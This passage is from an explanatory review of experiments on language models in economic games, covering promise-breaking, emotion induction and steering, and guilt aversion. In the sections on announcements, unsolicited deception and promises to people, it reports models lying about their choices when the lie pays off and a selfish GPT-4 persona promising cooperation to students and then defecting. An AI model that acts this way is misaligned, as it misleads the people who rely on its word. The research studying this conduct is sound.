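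The prompts may have encouraged this planning. Each agent had to state its intended action and its public message separately, which suggests that the two could differ. Later prompts repeated the agent's private plan, making it more likely that its final choice would match. As in the April experiment, the agents were also told to maximise their payout.

### When the broken promise is the kinder one

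The Llama agents broke 98.4% of their announcements in the Diner's Dilemma, slightly more than GPT-5.2 did, yet earned $2.99 each on average. They announced the expensive dish and then ordered the cheap one.

Ordering the cheap dish costs a diner $3.80, whatever the others do, and saves each of the other four $1.20. If the Llama agents had all kept their promises to order the expensive dish, each would have earned $2. By breaking them, they earned almost a dollar more each, the best result of the three models. An agent that broke its promise was therefore helping the others at its own expense, not cheating them.

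It is unclear why they did this, but it resembles neither guilt nor an attempt to win the others' trust. A diner who wanted to encourage the others to order the cheap dish would announce that dish. The Llama agents also gave each other an average trust rating of 1.07 out of 5, close to the lowest possible, although all of them were doing what was best for the group. The scale measured whether a player's actions matched its announcements, and theirs did not.

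Trust ratings could also rise among agents that treated each other badly. When the researchers put one Claude agent with four GPT-5.2 agents, all of them ordered the expensive dish in every round. At first, about 90% announced the cheap dish, but by the fourth round they all truthfully announced the expensive one. Trust rose from about 1.3 to 4.0, while everyone kept earning $2.

### When models read announcements differently

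In other mixed groups, at least one member did worse. A single Llama agent among four GPT-5.2 agents earned $0.82 per round in the Diner's Dilemma, while the GPT agents earned $2.37. Among four Claude agents, Llama earned $0.02 and the others $2.62. The gap lasted all ten rounds and grew when Llama announced last, after hearing all the others' announcements.

Shi and colleagues attribute this to the models interpreting announcements differently. Llama seems to treat them as commitments, so it orders the cheap dish when the others say they will. GPT-5.2 and Claude treat announcements as non-binding and order the expensive dish anyway.

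As a rough check, if the other four always ordered the expensive dish, Llama's payoffs imply that it ordered the cheap one in about 31% of rounds with GPT-5.2 and about 52% with Claude. That would make it more cooperative than its partners, but far less cooperative than in all-Llama groups, where it ordered the cheap dish nearly every time. But in those groups the other agents had announced the *expensive* dish, so an agent that trusted announcements would have expected them to order it.

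When two Llama agents played with three GPT-5.2 agents, Llama earned $2.85 more per round than GPT, an exception that the explanation does not predict. In games other than the Diner's Dilemma and public goods, Shi and colleagues found little sign that one model systematically took advantage of another's trust in announcements. They advise testing the particular combination of models before letting them work together, since no single model's record predicts the result.

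### Lying about a choice already made

In a related experiment, Taylor and Bergen (2025) tested whether models lie when they have made no promise. In *When Do Large Language Models Exhibit Unsolicited Deception?*, 18 models chose between two options, A and B, and then wrote a free-form message to another player, who would choose next. No prompt told the models to deceive. The researchers ran each condition 144 times and checked whether the message matched the choice.

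The main game was Matching Pennies, in which one player wins if the two choices match and the other wins if they differ. Suppose the model wins on a match and has chosen A. If it says so and the other player believes it, the other player picks B and the model loses. If it claims to have chosen B and is believed, the other player picks A and the model wins. No agreement could benefit both players, so a false message is closer to a bluff in poker than to a broken promise.

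All the models misreported their choice in at least some conditions. To find out whether they did so selectively, the researchers changed one feature at a time:

- With all payoffs set to zero, so that lying was pointless, 11 of the 18 models lied significantly less, though only four models' results for the payoff changes survived a correction for multiple tests.
- When the other player had already chosen, so that a message could change nothing, 11 models again lied less.
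- With the reminder that "lying is morally wrong", eight models lied less. GPT-4 Turbo stopped completely, while Llama 3 70B kept lying at a fairly high rate.

The second result is the most informative because it compares lies that could work with lies that couldn't. A model that lied out of habit or wrote messages at random would have lied equally often in both conditions. We would expect the difference from a model that calculates payoffs, but also from one that skilfully imitates people who bluff when it helps them.

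Reasoning seems to make models better at spotting when a lie is useful. Versions of Qwen3 and Mistral's models trained to reason at length lied far more in Matching Pennies than their ordinary counterparts. Models that scored higher on separate reasoning tests also tended to increase their lying more when it benefited them, with correlations of 0.53 to 0.59 in four of six comparisons. Taylor and Bergen note that the reasoning models also had more training in general, so the correlation does not show that reasoning was the cause.

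The models lied even in Stag Hunt, a game in which both players do best by choosing A together but B is safe. In 244 cases a model wrote that it would choose A and then chose B, encouraging the other player to take a risk that it avoided itself. The reverse happened in 66 cases. Saying A and choosing B is closer to breaking a promise than anything in Matching Pennies, because the other player loses by believing the message.

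### Promises to people

In all of these experiments the other players were models or characters described in a prompt. For *Large Language Models Overcome the Machine Penalty When Acting Fairly* (2024), Wang, Song and colleagues had 1,152 students at Chinese universities play the Prisoner's Dilemma for money, some with each other and some with GPT-4. The "machine penalty" is people's tendency to cooperate less with machines than with other people.

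Each student played ten rounds, with a new partner each time. Each player sent two messages, then chose whether to cooperate or defect. Both earned 70 points if both cooperated and 40 if both defected. If only one defected, the defector earned 80 and the cooperator 10. The prompt gave GPT-4 one of three personas. The cooperative one cared about its partner's payoff, the selfish one cared only about its own, and the fair one cared about both but put its own first.

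Almost every persona promised to cooperate almost every time, including the selfish one, which did so in 99.4% of cases. The cooperative persona kept its promises, the fair one occasionally broke them, and the selfish one frequently did. The prompt told all three to persuade their partner of the outcome they considered ideal, so the selfish persona's promises were a tactic that followed from its instructions.

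The students also broke promises, more often with machines than with each other. When they knew their partner was a machine, they cooperated with the fair persona about as often as with other people, but about 17 percentage points less often with the cooperative persona and 27 points less often with the selfish one. Students rated the cooperative persona as the most trustworthy and the least intelligent, which suggests that many of them thought they could safely exploit it.

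Wang and colleagues suggest that the fair persona did well partly because it sometimes broke its word, which made it seem cooperative but unwilling to be taken advantage of. This would fit Frank's view that a partner gains from being known to resist exploitation. But the experiment doesn't establish that breaking promises helped, because the personas also wrote different messages and the students paired with the fair persona were in a different city from the other groups. When students knew only that their partner might be a machine, the cooperative persona won 4 points less cooperation than the fair one, and the difference was not significant.

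Experts who read GPT-4's written reasoning attributed most of the fair persona's broken promises to fear of being cheated and dislike of unequal outcomes, and few to a plan to exploit the partner. The payoffs make fear a plausible reason. Defecting earns 10 more points than cooperating if the partner cooperates, but 30 more (40 instead of 10) if the partner defects, so the less a player believes the other's promise, the more it expects to gain by breaking its own.

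In simulations where the personas played each other, GPT-4 often took promises at face value. Its fair persona cooperated with the selfish one 44% of the time without messages and 77% of the time after the two had exchanged messages. Messages also raised the selfish persona's cooperation with the fair one from 3% to 35%, though it still defected in about two thirds of those games. The increase could mean that its promises influenced its choices, but GPT-4o's selfish persona never cooperated with the fair one, with or without messages.

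## Does something like anger drive the punishing?

Most of the choices described so far could come from something like anger, from a trained rule or from imitation. Researchers have tried to narrow down the cause by asking models how they feel before they choose, and by inducing an emotion to see whether the choice changes.

### Punishing on someone else's behalf

Liu, Dai and colleagues (2025), in *Outraged AI*, asked models about their feelings in a third-party punishment game. In each round, two players had earned 30 points together. One divided the points, and the other had to accept. The split was either equal (15:15) or favoured the divider, from 16:14 to 20:10.

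An observer with 10 points then saw the split and a price between 0 and 9 points. If she paid the price, the divider lost everything and the other player kept his share. If she didn't, all three kept what they had. The 60 rounds combined six splits with ten prices. Each round had a new pair of players, so the observer had nothing to gain from changing a divider's later behavior. An observer who cared only about her own points would never pay.

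Inequity aversion could make her pay, but it predicts a particular pattern. With three players, economists usually average the observer's dislike of inequality over the two others. If the divider keeps *d* points and punishing is free, the formula from the ultimatum game makes punishing better than doing nothing by

α(*d* − 10)/2 − 5β.

Each extra point the divider takes adds α/2 to this amount. The same calculation applies to an equal split, so an observer who minds being behind strongly enough would punish even a fair divider if it cost her nothing.

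Liu and colleagues compared 1,159 adults with 4,068 agents running on GPT-3.5, DeepSeek-V3 and two reasoning models, o3-mini and DeepSeek-R1. In the main experiment, 1,017 adults played the game, and each was also the template for one agent per model. The agent's prompt gave that person's age, gender and scores on five psychological measures. One of these was a justice-sensitivity scale, which measures how indignant people feel when they see others treated unfairly.

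Players rated their feelings twice per round, after seeing the split and after deciding. They gave one number for valence, from −100 (very unpleasant) to +100 (very pleasant), and another for arousal, the intensity of the feeling. The researchers used numbers because words such as "outrage" might have prompted the models to repeat memorised phrases. But these ratings can't separate anger from disgust or fear, which are also unpleasant and intense.

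### Punishment at the first unequal point

People punished more often when the split was more unequal and less often when punishing cost more. Raising the price by about three points cut their odds of punishing (the chance of punishing divided by the chance of not punishing) by more than half, even though a point was worth only 0.01 yuan, so the most expensive punishment cost about one US cent.

The odds of punishing were about 12 times as high for o3-mini as for people, 35 times for GPT-3.5 and 45 times for DeepSeek-R1. The models mostly accepted the equal split, but their punishment rate jumped at 16:14 and stayed high and steady up to 20:10. The price of punishing affected the models less than it affected people, and GPT-3.5 punished more often when punishing cost more.

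Punishment that jumps suddenly and then stays flat as splits become more unequal looks more like a rule to punish any unequal split than like anger or a dislike of inequality, both of which should grow with the offence. Liu and colleagues similarly compare the pattern to a bias in which models apply a learned "correct answer" with little regard to circumstances.

But the game may exaggerate the flatness. The observer could only take everything from the divider or do nothing, so a model that already punished nearly every 16:14 split had no way to punish a 20:10 split more harshly. The students in Fehr and Gächter's experiment could choose the size of the fine, so the experiment could show their punishment growing with the offence.

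The models' weak response to price doesn't show that they put principle above self-interest either, because the points were worth nothing to them. Their strong tendency to punish also doesn't carry over well to other games. In the public goods experiment described earlier, o3-mini's agents gave more rewards than punishments.

### Do the reported feelings explain the punishing?

Three of the four models reported worse feelings after unfair splits and better feelings after fair ones, and their ratings were more extreme than people's. After an unfair split, DeepSeek-R1's ratings were about 48 points lower than people's. GPT-3.5 gave negative ratings even to fair splits.

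Among the unfair splits, lower valence (a less pleasant reported mood) went with more punishment. After the researchers controlled for price, the correlation between valence and punishment was −0.73 for o3-mini, −0.62 for DeepSeek-R1 and −0.44 for DeepSeek-V3, but only −0.19 for people and −0.10 for GPT-3.5. Punishing also improved the reported mood of people and of every model except GPT-3.5. Liu and colleagues conclude that emotion and punishment are more closely linked in most of the models than in people.

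A strong correlation can arise in other ways. A model writes its rating before it chooses, so a rating of −60 is already in the text when it makes its choice. If it keeps its answers consistent, it will tend to punish, whether or not the number corresponds to any internal state. People's feelings and choices are noisier and don't have to match.

The personas may also contribute to the link between reported feelings and punishment. Agents running on the same model received different scores for justice sensitivity and emotional reactivity, and an agent with high scores could both report worse feelings and punish more. Liu and colleagues also ran 1,017 agents per model without personas, and the relationship between feelings and choices was less like the human one. They see this as a reason to use personas, but it also means that part of the resemblance came from telling the agents what their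 human counterparts were like.

The researchers trained a program to predict each decision from the inequality of the split, the price, and the valence and arousal ratings. It correctly predicted 77% of people's decisions and between 88% and 99% of the models'. Inequality contributed most to the predictions for people (34%), followed by price (31%). Valence contributed most for o3-mini (43%) and DeepSeek-R1 (41%). These shares are hard to interpret because the ratings are responses to the split. When two predictors contain much of the same information, their shares are weak evidence of which one caused the choice.

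As punishing became more expensive, the part of the effect of unfairness that ran through reported emotion shrank in people, but in o3-mini it tripled between low and high prices. Liu and colleagues suggest that emotion is decisive in reasoning models when the trade-off is hard. Another possibility is that these models punished almost automatically when the price was low, which left little variation for the emotion ratings to predict.

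### Does asking about feelings cause more punishment?

Correlations can't show that a feeling caused a choice, so Liu and colleagues ran the models again without asking them to report any feelings. Both people and models punished more when asked about their feelings. The researchers argue that this shows the models didn't merely inherit the link between emotion and punishment from their training text, and that an intermediate emotional state may be guiding their decisions.

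The experiment can't rule out that the model is only following a pattern in its training text. The question about feelings adds emotional language to the prompt, and the model then describes its own unpleasant mood. In human writing, people who have just said how bad an unfair deal makes them feel often go on to do something about it. A model that had learned only this pattern would also punish more after the question.

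The effect sizes raise a further problem. The table combines the published coefficients to show how many times higher the odds of punishing were when players had to report their feelings. Doubling the odds raises a 50% chance of punishing to 67%, and multiplying them by 11 raises it to 92%.

| Player | Correlation between valence and punishing | Odds of punishing when asked about feelings, compared with not asked |
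|---|---|---|
| o3-mini | −0.73 | 2.1 times |
| DeepSeek-R1 | −0.62 | 5.5 times |
| DeepSeek-V3 | −0.44 | 11 times |
| GPT-3.5 | −0.10 | 170 times |
| People | −0.19 | 2.0 times |

If the question strengthened a state that was already driving the choices, it should have had the largest effect on models whose feelings and choices were most closely linked. Among the four models, the order is exactly the reverse. GPT-3.5, whose ratings barely predicted its punishments, changed the most, and o3-mini changed no more than people did. One could reply that reasoning models consider the emotional side of the scene without being asked, so the question adds little. But that reply can't explain the huge effect on GPT-3.5, which looks like a reaction to the wording. (The human row is only a rough comparison, because the people in this part of the study saw more unequal splits than the models did.)

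To check whether merely stopping to report two numbers makes players more punitive, Liu and colleagues had players solve simple sums as a control and report the answers on the same kind of grid they used for their feelings. The sums made no difference to how much the 66 people who did them punished, and people punished more after reporting feelings than after reporting sums. Liu and colleagues also describe an arithmetic prompt for the models, but they give results only for people.

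Even if we had results for models, arithmetic problems would be too weak a control, because they contain no emotional language. A better control would be to ask the model to rate how the cheated player feels. If that raised punishment just as much, we could explain the effect without referring to the model's own state.

DeepSeek-R1's written reasoning contained relatively more emotional words than people's explanations, which contained more words about fairness. Liu and colleagues regard this as further support. But the prompts asked for emotional ratings and included a score for emotional reactivity, so some emotional words were to be expected.

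### People punish less when they can tell the offender

In people, expressing an emotion can reduce punishment. When Xiao and Houser (2005) let responders in an ultimatum game send the proposer a written message, the responders rejected fewer unfair offers. The message was free, as *Heartbeat and Economic Decisions* points out, so responders could express their feelings without giving up their share. If people punish partly to tell someone that they are angry, they have less need to punish once they have said so.

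The result seems to contradict the finding that people punished more after rating their feelings, but the audience was different. Philippsen, Mieth and colleagues (2023) tested this difference directly in *Communicating emotions, but not expressing them privately, reduces moral punishment*. Participants played one-shot Prisoner's Dilemmas against partners whose moves were preprogrammed. They could then spend up to 9 cents to take ten times what they spent from the partner.

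In the first experiment, 101 of the 203 participants rated their valence and arousal before deciding whether to punish, knowing that the partner would see the ratings. They punished partners who had exploited them slightly less than the other participants did. In the second experiment, some participants made the same ratings privately. This did not reduce their punishment of exploiters, but it made them cooperate less and somewhat more inclined to punish partners regardless of what the partners had done.

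Liu's models were in the private condition because no one in the game saw their ratings. Their increased punishment therefore resembles what people do when they focus on their feelings but can't share them with the offender.

People don't always punish less when they feel better, though. In *Generalized Negative Reciprocity in the Dictator Game*, writing to someone who had made an unfair division eased the writers' negative feelings, and the researchers found no difference between messages they forwarded and those they didn't. In Philippsen's experiments, by contrast, punishment fell only when the partner saw the ratings.

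These human results suggest testing how letting a model send the divider an angry message affects its punishment. If a state like anger drives the punishment and works as it does in people, the message should reduce the punishment. If emotional language simply makes a punitive choice more likely to follow, the message should increase it. Liu and colleagues did not run this test.

### Telling a model that it is angry

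In *The Good, the Bad, and the Hulk-like GPT*, Mozikov, Severin and colleagues (2024) induced emotions instead of asking about them. They gave GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 prompts that assigned the models anger, sadness, happiness, disgust or fear. The prompts gave no reason for the emotion, attributed it to the other player, or attributed it to an unrelated event.

When prompted to be angry, GPT-3.5 rejected every offer in the ultimatum game, even offers of almost the whole sum, whatever the cause of the anger. Disgust had nearly the same effect, although the model accepted 20% of fair offers. Sadness and fear also lowered its acceptance rate, and happiness raised it.

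GPT-3.5 appears to have treated "angry" as an instruction to say no, since it refused even a very generous offer, which anger at being cheated can't explain. When the researchers asked it to reason step by step first, it accepted more of the favourable offers, but anger still made it refuse far more often than made sense.

GPT-4 behaved more sensibly, accepting every offer of 20% or more and half of the 10% offers when it had no assigned emotion. Anger lowered its acceptance rate more than any other emotion did, but it still accepted every offer of more than half the money. The effect of anger therefore depended on the offer, as it does in people. GPT-4 could have something analogous to anger, or it could just be better at imitating an angry person.

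Later in 2024, Mozikov, Severin and colleagues, in *EAI*, repeated the experiment with 11 models, including GPT-4o, Claude 3 Opus and two versions of Llama 2. Anger lowered the acceptance rate in all 11 with English prompts, and in all six also tested in Russian. In a public goods game, anger and disgust made the proprietary models more inclined to free ride. These players could only withhold their own contributions, whereas an angry person in such a game might pay to fine the free riders.

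GPT-3.5's emotional shifts resembled people's with English prompts but not with Russian ones, while GigaChat, a model trained mainly on Russian, did better in Russian. We would expect this if models learn from text how an angry or sad person behaves.

How human-like the shifts look also depends on which human experiments they are compared with. In English, disgust made all 11 models reject more offers, but in that study's human benchmark it raised acceptance. In an earlier experiment that the same group cites, people rejected more offers when they felt disgust towards the proposer, while disgust with another cause had little effect.

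### Inducing an emotion without naming it

In *Can Induced Emotion Bias LLM Behaviors in Sequential Decision Making?*, Ho, Zhu and colleagues (2026) had the model imagine and describe a scene that would make someone angry, anxious, sad or happy, without naming the emotion. They then put the description into the conversation as the model's own experience.

The models then played the Iowa Gambling Task, in which a player draws repeatedly from four decks. Two decks pay $100 per draw but lose money in the long run, while the other two pay $50 and make money. On average, the induced emotions did not significantly change how well the models learned to choose the better decks, whereas in people, mood affects early choices.

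Anger had effects in some settings, but they were inconsistent. In a simple version of the agent, it made two Qwen models try fewer decks in the first ten rounds, while GPT-oss-20b and Llama 3.1 8B tried more.

These results are only indirect evidence about punishment, because a deck of cards can't treat anyone unfairly, and an analogue of anger might affect choices only when there is someone to blame. They do suggest that the large effects of "you are angry" don't extend to every decision. Both the task and the way of inducing the emotion differed from Mozikov's, so it is unclear which difference made the effects smaller.

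### Changing the model's internal activity

Steering avoids emotional language in the prompt altogether. Researchers find an emotion vector, a direction in the model's internal activity that corresponds to an emotion, and add it while the model runs. (How models come to have such directions, and when they become active without steering, is the subject of a later section.)

Tak and colleagues compared steering with emotional prompts, mainly in Qwen3-4B. The model played the responder in one-shot ultimatum games with totals from $5 to $15, and received every whole-dollar offer below half. Sadness and disgust raised the rejection rate, as some human studies have found. Most of the other models they tested also rejected more offers, and the main exception was the ordinary version of Olmo 3 7B.

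The researchers attribute this consistency to the training data, which probably includes many descriptions of how emotions affect the ultimatum game because the game is so widely studied. The design has another weakness, which matters because of how GPT-3.5 behaved. Every offer was unfair, so the experiment can't distinguish a model that became more sensitive to unfairness from one that became more likely to reject any offer. Including fair and generous offers would have shown the difference.

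Anger was tested in short legal stories rather than in this game. In each story, someone's negligence or wrongdoing had caused harm, such as a salesman hiding a defect in a used car. Anger made Qwen3-4B recommend more severe punishment, as it does in people. With written reasoning switched off, steering towards anger had a weaker or even opposite effect on blame and punishment in some models.

Other results make it doubtful that the anger vector represented anger alone. Angry people recommend less public assistance for those in financial trouble, but steering Qwen3-4B towards anger made it recommend more. Tak and colleagues suggest that the vector may have mixed anger at a person with moral outrage on someone's behalf. This mixture could still make a model punish an unfair divider, but it would differ from the personal anger a responder feels at being treated unfairly.

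Prompts and steering also affected the models' reasoning differently. With an emotional prompt, the model reasoned calmly about what a person with that emotion would do, and the effects were often extreme. Even a prompt for mild fear made Qwen3-4B refuse every gamble. With steering, the reasoning took on an emotional tone, and the model gambled less but still took the odds into account. Steering's effects were smaller, less reliable and more like those of emotions in people.

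### Do random directions do the same?

Lin, Du and colleagues (2026), in *On Emotion-Sensitive Decision Making of Small Language Model Agents*, checked whether random vectors change choices as much as emotion vectors do. They steered 23 small models, of up to about 4 billion parameters, in seven types of game, including the ultimatum and trust games. They set the games in workplace stories or scenarios from the strategy games Diplomacy and StarCraft II, so that the models couldn't just recall the textbook versions.

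They obtained vectors for anger, joy, fear, disgust, sadness and surprise from descriptions of emotional events written by ordinary people. They then measured the size of the shift, which is the average distance between the steered and unsteered choices as a percentage of the possible range. They also measured the human-direction shift, which counts a change as positive if it goes the way human experiments predict and negative if it goes the other way. For example, a responder steered toward anger who switches from accepting to rejecting counts as +100% on both measures, while the opposite switch counts as +100% on size and −100% on direction.

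The table shows results for four of the models when they reasoned step by step. The first four columns of numbers are averages over the games, and the last covers only the responder in the ultimatum game.

| Model | Size of shift, emotion vectors | Size of shift, random vectors | Human-direction shift, emotion vectors | Human-direction shift, random vectors | Human-direction shift as ultimatum responder |
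|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 0.5B | 37.6% | 38.4% | 6.1% | 0.8% | 32.0% |
| Zamba2 2.7B | 32.9% | 33.6% | 6.2% | 0.3% | 33.8% |
| Qwen3 4B | 23.9% | 24.5% | 1.4% | 0.3% | 5.0% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 24.6% | 25.2% | 0.0% | 0.1% | −0.4% |

In all 23 models, steering with random vectors changed choices slightly more than steering with emotion vectors did. A large change after steering is therefore not, by itself, evidence that an emotion affects the choice. The change may come only from interfering with a small model's activity.

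The direction of the change is more informative. When models played the responder in the ultimatum game, emotion vectors shifted choices the way emotions shift human choices in 20 of the 23 models when they reasoned step by step, and in all 23 when they didn't, though the shift was slight in many of them. This is the best evidence in these experiments that something corresponding to an emotion can influence whether a model punishes unfairness. But it does not isolate anger, because the figures pool all six emotions. A happy responder who accepted more offers would raise the score as much as an angry one who rejected more. The effect was also small in Qwen3 4B, the model Tak and colleagues relied on most.

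The other games gave weaker results. In a bidding game that tempts players to keep raising their bids to recover their losses, several models shifted slightly in the opposite direction from humans. As trustees, most models shifted in the same direction as humans, but usually by less than 10%.

It's also uncertain how well the vectors represented the emotions. To check this, the researchers steered Qwen2.5 models one layer at a time (layers are the successive stages in which a model processes text) and asked them to name their current emotion. At the strengths tested, the anger vector made "anger" the preferred answer at only 14 to 29 of the 88 layers, and the fear vector made "fear" the preferred answer at no more than seven.

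Step-by-step reasoning made 18 of the 23 models more sensitive to steering. In Qwen3 models, choices changed more as the reasoning became longer and contained more emotional words. Mozikov and colleagues found the opposite with GPT-3.5, which became less extreme when it reasoned first. The difference may be due to the methods, since a model given an emotional prompt can still reason its way back to a sensible answer, while steering affects the reasoning too. When Tak and colleagues steered Qwen3-4B only during its reasoning and not its final answer, its choices between gambles shifted about as much as when they steered it throughout.

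## Does something like guilt make models keep faith and make amends?

Frank argues that guilt makes promises believable. Guilt should also lead people who have cheated to apologise and make amends. Researchers who induced emotions in language models mostly left out guilt, so the available evidence comes from how models treat promises and apologies.

It is hard to infer motives from behaviour alone. *Methods, Models, and the Evolution of Moral Psychology* (O'Connor, 2019) describes this difficulty in explaining how guilt evolved. Natural selection acts on behaviour, so any trait that produces the right behaviour might be enough. Similarly, a language model might keep its promises without anything like guilt. Economists have found ways to separate some of the possible motives in people.

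### Guilt as a dislike of letting someone down

In *Promises and Partnership*, Charness and Dufwenberg (2006) ran a one-shot trust game in which the trustee could send the trustor a written message before the trustor chose.

| What happens | Trustor gets | Trustee gets |
|---|---|---|
| Trustor stays out | $5 | $5 |
| Trustor goes in, trustee keeps the money | $0 | $14 |
| Trustor goes in, trustee cooperates | $12 with a chance of 5/6, otherwise $0 (average $10) | $10 |

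The trustee cooperated by choosing to roll a die, and the trustor got nothing if it came up one. A trustor who ended with nothing couldn't tell whether the trustee had cheated or rolled a one. Self-interested players never reach the trustee's choice and end with $5 each.

Charness and Dufwenberg proposed that people keep promises because they feel guilty about letting others down. Under guilt aversion, a player's satisfaction is

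own payoff − θ × (what the player believes the other expects − what the other gets),

where the bracket counts only if it is positive, and θ measures how much the player minds. Let τ be how likely the trustee thinks the trustor finds it that the trustee will cooperate. It is a belief about a belief. Since cooperation is worth $10 to the trustor on average, the trustee believes the trustor expects 10τ dollars. Keeping the money leaves the trustor with nothing, so it is worth

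14 − θ × 10τ

to the trustee, while cooperating is worth 10. The trustee cooperates when θτ is at least 0.4.

A trustee with θ = 0.6 who thinks the trustor gives her a 50% chance of cooperating values keeping the money at 14 − 3 = 11, so she keeps it. If she promises to cooperate and thinks the promise has raised that chance to 80%, she values keeping the money at 14 − 4.8 = 9.2, so she cooperates. She keeps the promise only because she thinks the trustor believed it. A trustee with θ below 0.4 breaks the promise whatever the trustor believes.

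To measure τ, the experimenters asked trustors to guess what share of trustees would cooperate. They then asked trustees to guess the average guess of the trustors who had chosen to go in, and paid $5 for a guess within five percentage points. Trustees who guessed higher cooperated more often. Allowing messages raised both expectations and cooperation.

Some people still broke their promises. Charness and Dufwenberg published the messages, and in one of them a trustee wrote that he would roll the die, giving the trustor a 5/6 chance of $12. The trustor went in, and the trustee kept the money.

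*Comment on "Promises and Partnership"* repeated the experiment under a double-blind procedure to test whether the trustees were only trying to look good to the experimenters, and the results were statistically indistinguishable from the originals. There is also some evidence that θ is related to guilt as psychologists understand it. *Functional Connectivity Basis and Underlying Cognitive Mechanisms for Gender Differences* found that the guilt sensitivity people show in trust games is related to their scores on questionnaires about guilt, but not about shame.

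### Expectations or the promise itself?

Vanberg (2008), in *Why Do People Keep Their Promises?*, pointed out that these results also fit a rival account, in which people dislike breaking their word whatever others expect. Someone who intends to cooperate for that reason may well assume that others can predict it. She will then report a high τ, but that belief is a result of her intention, not its cause. In Charness and Dufwenberg's experiment, promises and expectations rose together, so nobody could tell which mattered.

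Vanberg switched partners to separate the effect of making a promise from the effect of the partner's expectations. Pairs of students chatted by computer, and most promised to cooperate if they got the chance. The computer then made one student in each pair the dictator, who faced the same choice as Charness and Dufwenberg's trustee, in euros. It also gave half of the dictators a new partner, who had been chatting with someone else. The dictators knew about the switch and could read their new partner's earlier chat, but the partners did not know they had been switched. A partner who had received a promise therefore expected the same amount whether or not his dictator had made it.

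The table shows how dictators behaved after promising to cooperate. The last column shows how strongly they thought their partner expected cooperation, from 0 to 1.

| Partner | Cooperated | Expectation the dictator attributed to the partner |
|---|---|---|
| The person who had received the dictator's promise | 73% | 0.80 |
| A new partner, promised cooperation by someone else | 54% | 0.76 |
| A new partner, promised nothing | 52% | 0.62 |

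Dictators kept their own promises far more often than they kept promises a stranger had made, although they thought both kinds of partner expected about as much. They treated the last two groups almost alike, although they thought one expected noticeably more than the other. The last row contains only 56 choices. Dictators who had promised nothing and stayed with the same partner cooperated 52% of the time. Vanberg concluded that people value keeping promises for its own sake.

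Ederer and Stremitzer (2017), in *Promises and expectations*, objected that the switch also broke the link between the person who made the promise and the person who relied on it. People may care about others' expectations only when they created them. Their own design kept the link and varied the expectations at random.

A dictator sent a message to a recipient, who then decided whether to stay in the game. Both then learned whether the chance that the dictator would be able to give anything was 5/6 or 1/6. Only the dictator found out whether she could. So after the same promise, a dictator who could give might face a recipient who expected a lot or one who expected little. She could give at most $12, and every $3 she gave cost her $1.

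Dictators who had made a promise gave $7.08 on average when the odds had been good and $6.48 when they had been poor, a small but highly significant difference. When dictators had sent a message without a promise, or no message, the odds made no significant difference. Ederer and Stremitzer conclude that guilt aversion is real but depends on having made a promise. The evidence for that dependence is weaker, because the dictators chose for themselves whether to promise, and the gap after a promise was not significantly larger than the gap after other messages.

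Dictators who had made a promise thought recipients expected about $7.18 when the odds were good and $1.28 when they were poor. This difference of almost $6 raised their gifts by only 60 cents. If they had just wanted to avoid giving less than recipients expected, they would have given no more than $1.28 when the odds were poor, about a fifth of what they actually gave. Most of what they gave must therefore have come from generosity or a dislike of breaking their word.

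Ederer and Stremitzer also estimated guilt aversion for 104 individual dictators, using a version of the formula that penalises large shortfalls more heavily and allows for altruism. Slightly under half showed no guilt aversion. About a quarter were so guilt-averse that they gave roughly what they thought the recipient expected, and the rest fell in between. So guilt aversion seems to be a trait that some people have and others lack, and an average across people doesn't show this.

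### The other "guilt parameter"

Economists also use the word guilt for Fehr and Schmidt's β, the dislike of being ahead. The difference shows up in Charness and Dufwenberg's game. A trustee who keeps the money is $14 ahead. If she rolls the die, she ends up $2 behind with a chance of 5/6 and $10 ahead with a chance of 1/6. With an α of zero, she cooperates when

14 − 14β < 10 − (1/6) × 10β,

that is, when β is above about 0.32. Nothing in this condition depends on what the trustor expects, so a promise cannot change her choice.

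The guilt parameters that researchers have fitted to language models are of this kind, including Corazzini and colleagues' figure for Gemma, discussed earlier. Lu, Dhanda and colleagues (2026) estimated another for GPT-4o in *Aligning Large Language Model Agents with Rational and Moral Preferences*. In each of 50 sessions, the model played 18 versions of three games: the trust game, the ultimatum game and a Prisoner's Dilemma in which one player moves first. The researchers estimated β at 0.61 for GPT-4o and 0.24 for 112 people who had played the same versions.

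GPT-4o cooperated much more often than people did. It repaid a trustor 95% of the time, compared with 33% for people, and returned cooperation 98% of the time, compared with 31%. But it barely reacted to the payoffs. As the temptation not to repay changed, the share of people who repaid ranged from 18% to 51%, while GPT-4o's repayment rate stayed between 86% and 100%.

This makes the value of 0.61 less informative than it looks. In the trust game with the strongest temptation, a trustee who keeps everything gets 90 points and leaves the trustor with 10, while repaying gives both players 50. If only β matters, repaying is better when 90 − 80β is below 50, which means β is above 0.5. Cooperating in the hardest case of the Prisoner's Dilemma requires a β of about 0.56. Any value above that implies cooperation in all twelve versions, but so does a simple habit of cooperating when the other player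 has cooperated. Lu and colleagues suggest that GPT-4o may be following such a rule, and warn against giving the parameters a psychological meaning.

The estimates also vary between papers that describe the same design. *AI Governance Grounded in Experimental Economics*, by Chen, Hansen and Lu, gives GPT-4o a β of 0.67 and an α of 0.18, about five times the α of 0.035 that Lu and colleagues report. The pattern doesn't extend to the small reasoning models. Lu and colleagues found that o3-mini and o4-mini almost never cooperated, except by accepting offers in the ultimatum game.

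GPT-4o also predicted that others would behave worse than it did, with 64% of trustees repaying. Lu and colleagues take the gap as a sign of incoherence, since people's predictions roughly match their own choices. But guilt aversion depends on what the trustee thinks the trustor expects, which the experiment did not measure.

### A test that nobody seems to have run

No published study appears to have fitted the expectation-based θ to a language model, or to have tested one in Vanberg's game or Ederer and Stremitzer's. Shi and colleagues' experiments cannot substitute for such studies because they did not vary the other players' expectations separately from what the model had announced.

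The closest evidence concerns who can cancel a promise. *Who May Release an Agent's Promise?* (2026) placed models in a simulated workplace chat where they had promised something to one person, the creditor. An agent that cared about letting the creditor down would drop the promise once the creditor said it no longer mattered, but keep it if a bystander told it to stop. Smaller models kept promises even after the creditor had released them, as they would if they followed a fixed rule. Larger models and reasoning models dropped promises when anyone directly told them to, and nearly all the models resumed a cancelled promise when a bystander told them to. Neither group followed the creditor's wishes. When the prompt included a rule about who may release a promise, the models stopped deferring to the wrong people. However, the chats were synthetic, and the other participants' replies were scripted.

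In a proper test, the model would write its own promise, and the experimenters would separately vary the other player's expectations and the money the model could make by breaking the promise. If keeping the promise always pays $10, then under guilt aversion the payoff needed to make the model break it differs for each level of expectation, as the table shows.

| Player | Breaks the promise above, if the partner expects $8 | Breaks it above, if the partner expects $4 |
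|---|---|---|
| Cares only about money | $10 | $10 |
| Guilt aversion, θ = 0.6 | $14.80 | $12.40 |
| Minds breaking its word as much as losing $3 | $13 | $13 |
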